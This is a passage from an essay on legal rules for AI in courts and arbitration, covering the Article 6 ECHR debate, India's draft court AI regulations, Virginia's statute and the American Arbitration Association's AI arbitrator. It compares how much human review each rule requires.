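Vos bases part of his argument on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It entitles anyone facing a criminal charge, or involved in a dispute about civil rights and obligations, to a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos thinks an AI can "probably never" be such a tribunal, but he acknowledges that some people disagree and says he can see both sides.

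In his 2025 speech, he argued that a machine can only imitate independence, because its programming and training dictate its response. He recognized that upbringing and education shape human judges too, so he put more weight on the argument that machines have no emotions and can't show mercy or sympathy.

Sympathy is an odd test of impartiality, however. The judges in the war-crimes experiment favored the likable defendant, which an impartial tribunal would not have done. Mercy may be a good reason to want a human judge, but it is hard to read the words "independent and impartial" as requiring it.

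The European Court of Human Rights normally judges a tribunal's independence by how its members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether they appear independent. By these criteria, a model's independence would depend more on who controls it than on the fact that it is a machine. A model would fail if a minister could have it retrained after an unwelcome ruling. It would do better if an independent body controlled it and nobody could alter it during a case.

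Opponents of AI tribunals have better support in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020). The court held that a tribunal must by its nature consist of judges chosen on merit, which includes moral integrity as well as technical competence. That would exclude machines if only a person can have moral integrity, but the case was about a minister's irregular appointment of human judges, and the court had no reason to consider machines.

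A government might avoid the question by letting people appeal to a human. The European Court of Human Rights has long allowed administrative bodies that don't meet the requirements of Article 6 to decide disputes first, as long as a proper court can then fully review the decision. A machine might be able to decide benefit claims on the same terms. This would protect only people who appealed, and those with the least money or confidence might not appeal.

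Vos also suggested that if a machine can't be a tribunal, using machine learning to inform any judicial decision might breach Article 6. That seems too strong, since a judge who consults a textbook still decides the case. But a model, unlike a textbook, can propose the whole answer, and Vos thinks the hardest problem in this area is where to draw the line between helping a judge and deciding the case.

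### India's draft and Virginia's statute

India's proposed rules would draw that line firmly. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) appeared as a draft on 3 June, with public comments open until 15 July. The rules would cover every court in the country, as well as tribunals, but would take effect in each court only once the relevant chief justice issues a formal notice.

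Under the draft, a human judge must be "the determinative authority in all adjudicative decisions". AI output on a sentence or the outcome of a case is only advice, which the judge must evaluate independently. The judge alone is accountable and can't excuse a bad decision by blaming a hallucination or a system nobody can explain. These rules assume that a human judge adds independent judgment and can be held responsible.

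The draft weakens this elsewhere. It requires reasonable care to verify an AI output before using it, but lets the responsible officer skip verification by recording reasons in writing. It also presumes that courts should adopt AI unless there is a reason not to. A busy court could therefore adopt many AI systems and often leave their outputs unchecked, as long as it recorded its reasons.

The draft also bans AI scores for flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility and "the credibility of parties or witnesses". The ban on credibility scores fits the evidence, since no system has been shown to work reliably on testimony. The ban on bail scores is harder to defend on accuracy, because algorithms in the American studies predicted missed court dates and new arrests better than most judges did. Those results may not carry over to India, though, and there may be other reasons for the ban, such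 as concern about discrimination.

In the United States, Virginia has had a narrower rule since July 2025. A state statute requires a human, either a judicial officer or another responsible person, to make every decision about matters such as pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Defendants can challenge the use of an AI tool's recommendation where the law otherwise allows. The statute ensures that someone is responsible for each decision, but it doesn't specify what that person must read or how much weight the recommendation may carry, so a judge could comply by adopting every recommendation.

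### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers such cases, launched an "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025 for cases where both parties opt in. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) explains that the system was trained on the association's past construction awards and refined with examples labeled by experts.

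Suppose a builder claims $20,000 for extra work and the owner replies that the contract already covered it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the case would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Both sides submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources.
2. The AI summarizes them, and each side corrects any mistakes about its own case.
3. The AI prepares summaries of the whole dispute, on which the parties comment.
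4. A human arbitrator reviews and edits the AI's summaries of the key issues, then gives feedback on its analysis of them.
5. The AI drafts an award, which the human revises as needed and issues.

The parties' review is a sensible addition because the builder knows what she claimed and has good reason to object if the summary leaves out an invoice. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the AI accepts every invoice but misreads the clause on extra work, only the human arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is final. The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% sooner, but it gives no figure for how often its arbitrators change a draft.

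The American Arbitration Association said it started with these cases partly because they lack witnesses. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published three weeks before the launch, describes them as disputes with "no live witnesses" where speed matters most. Asked whether the system suited complex or subjective cases, the association answered "Not yet" and again mentioned the absence of live witnesses and complex factual issues. In its launch announcement, the association gave a different reason, saying that a narrow type of case allowed it to test the system's accuracy and oversight. In the association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, its president, Bridget McCormack, likewise discusses choosing a "closed-universe" type of case.

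So avoiding live testimony was a stated reason, but these explanations do not mention credibility or claim that humans are better at reading witnesses. A documents-only case would be easier for an AI system even if nobody thought demeanor showed whether a witness was honest, because everything the decision depends on is already in the file and nobody has to be questioned.

In April 2026, the law firm Dechert wrote that other types of dispute would follow later in the year, and the association now accepts commercial as well as construction cases. Cases must still have two parties and rely only on documents, so the expansion has not tested the system on live witnesses.

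Courts may also limit how much arbitrators rely on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports on an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. The article raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance in an award without obvious mistakes, such as invented cases. Under the association's process, the parties at least know that an AI wrote the draft, but they can't compare the draft with the final award to see what the human added.

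### Half a minute per case

One way to compare these rules is by whether they would let a judge or arbitrator approve each AI draft after half a minute, without opening the case file.

| Rule | Would half a minute be enough? |
|---|---|
| Virginia's statute | Probably, since a human formally makes the decision |
| GDPR Article 22 | Doubtful after the SCHUFA ruling, unless an exception applies |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Unclear: the overseer needs training and authority, but there is no minimum time |
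| English guidance | No, because judges must read the documents |
| India's draft | No, because judges must evaluate the advice independently |
| AI arbitrator | No, because the arbitrator has to review the analysis and any comments from the parties |
| Vos's consent rule | Unclear without consent, because Vos has not said when assistance becomes a decision |

Virginia's statute comes closest to requiring only that a human be present. Such a rule may make a procedure seem fairer, as minimal human review did in the American experiments, but it does nothing to ensure that anyone catches mistakes.

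The English guidance is more useful because it directs the judge to evidence that can show the model is wrong. It would be more useful still if judges had to record what they had checked. The arbitration process provides some of this checking by letting the parties correct the record, even if the arbitrator is in a hurry. India's draft requires independent evaluation but does not specify that the judge must read the evidence, so its value would depend on how courts applied it.

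The Convention and Vos's consent rule help preserve many independent judges who could refuse an unjust order, a protection that accuracy tests can't measure. If people can insist on a human judge, a government has to keep enough judges to hear them.

None of these rules cites the ability to read demeanor as a reason for requiring a human. India's draft comes closest to addressing demeanor. It would bar machines from scoring a witness's credibility, but it would still let judges disbelieve a witness for seeming nervous.
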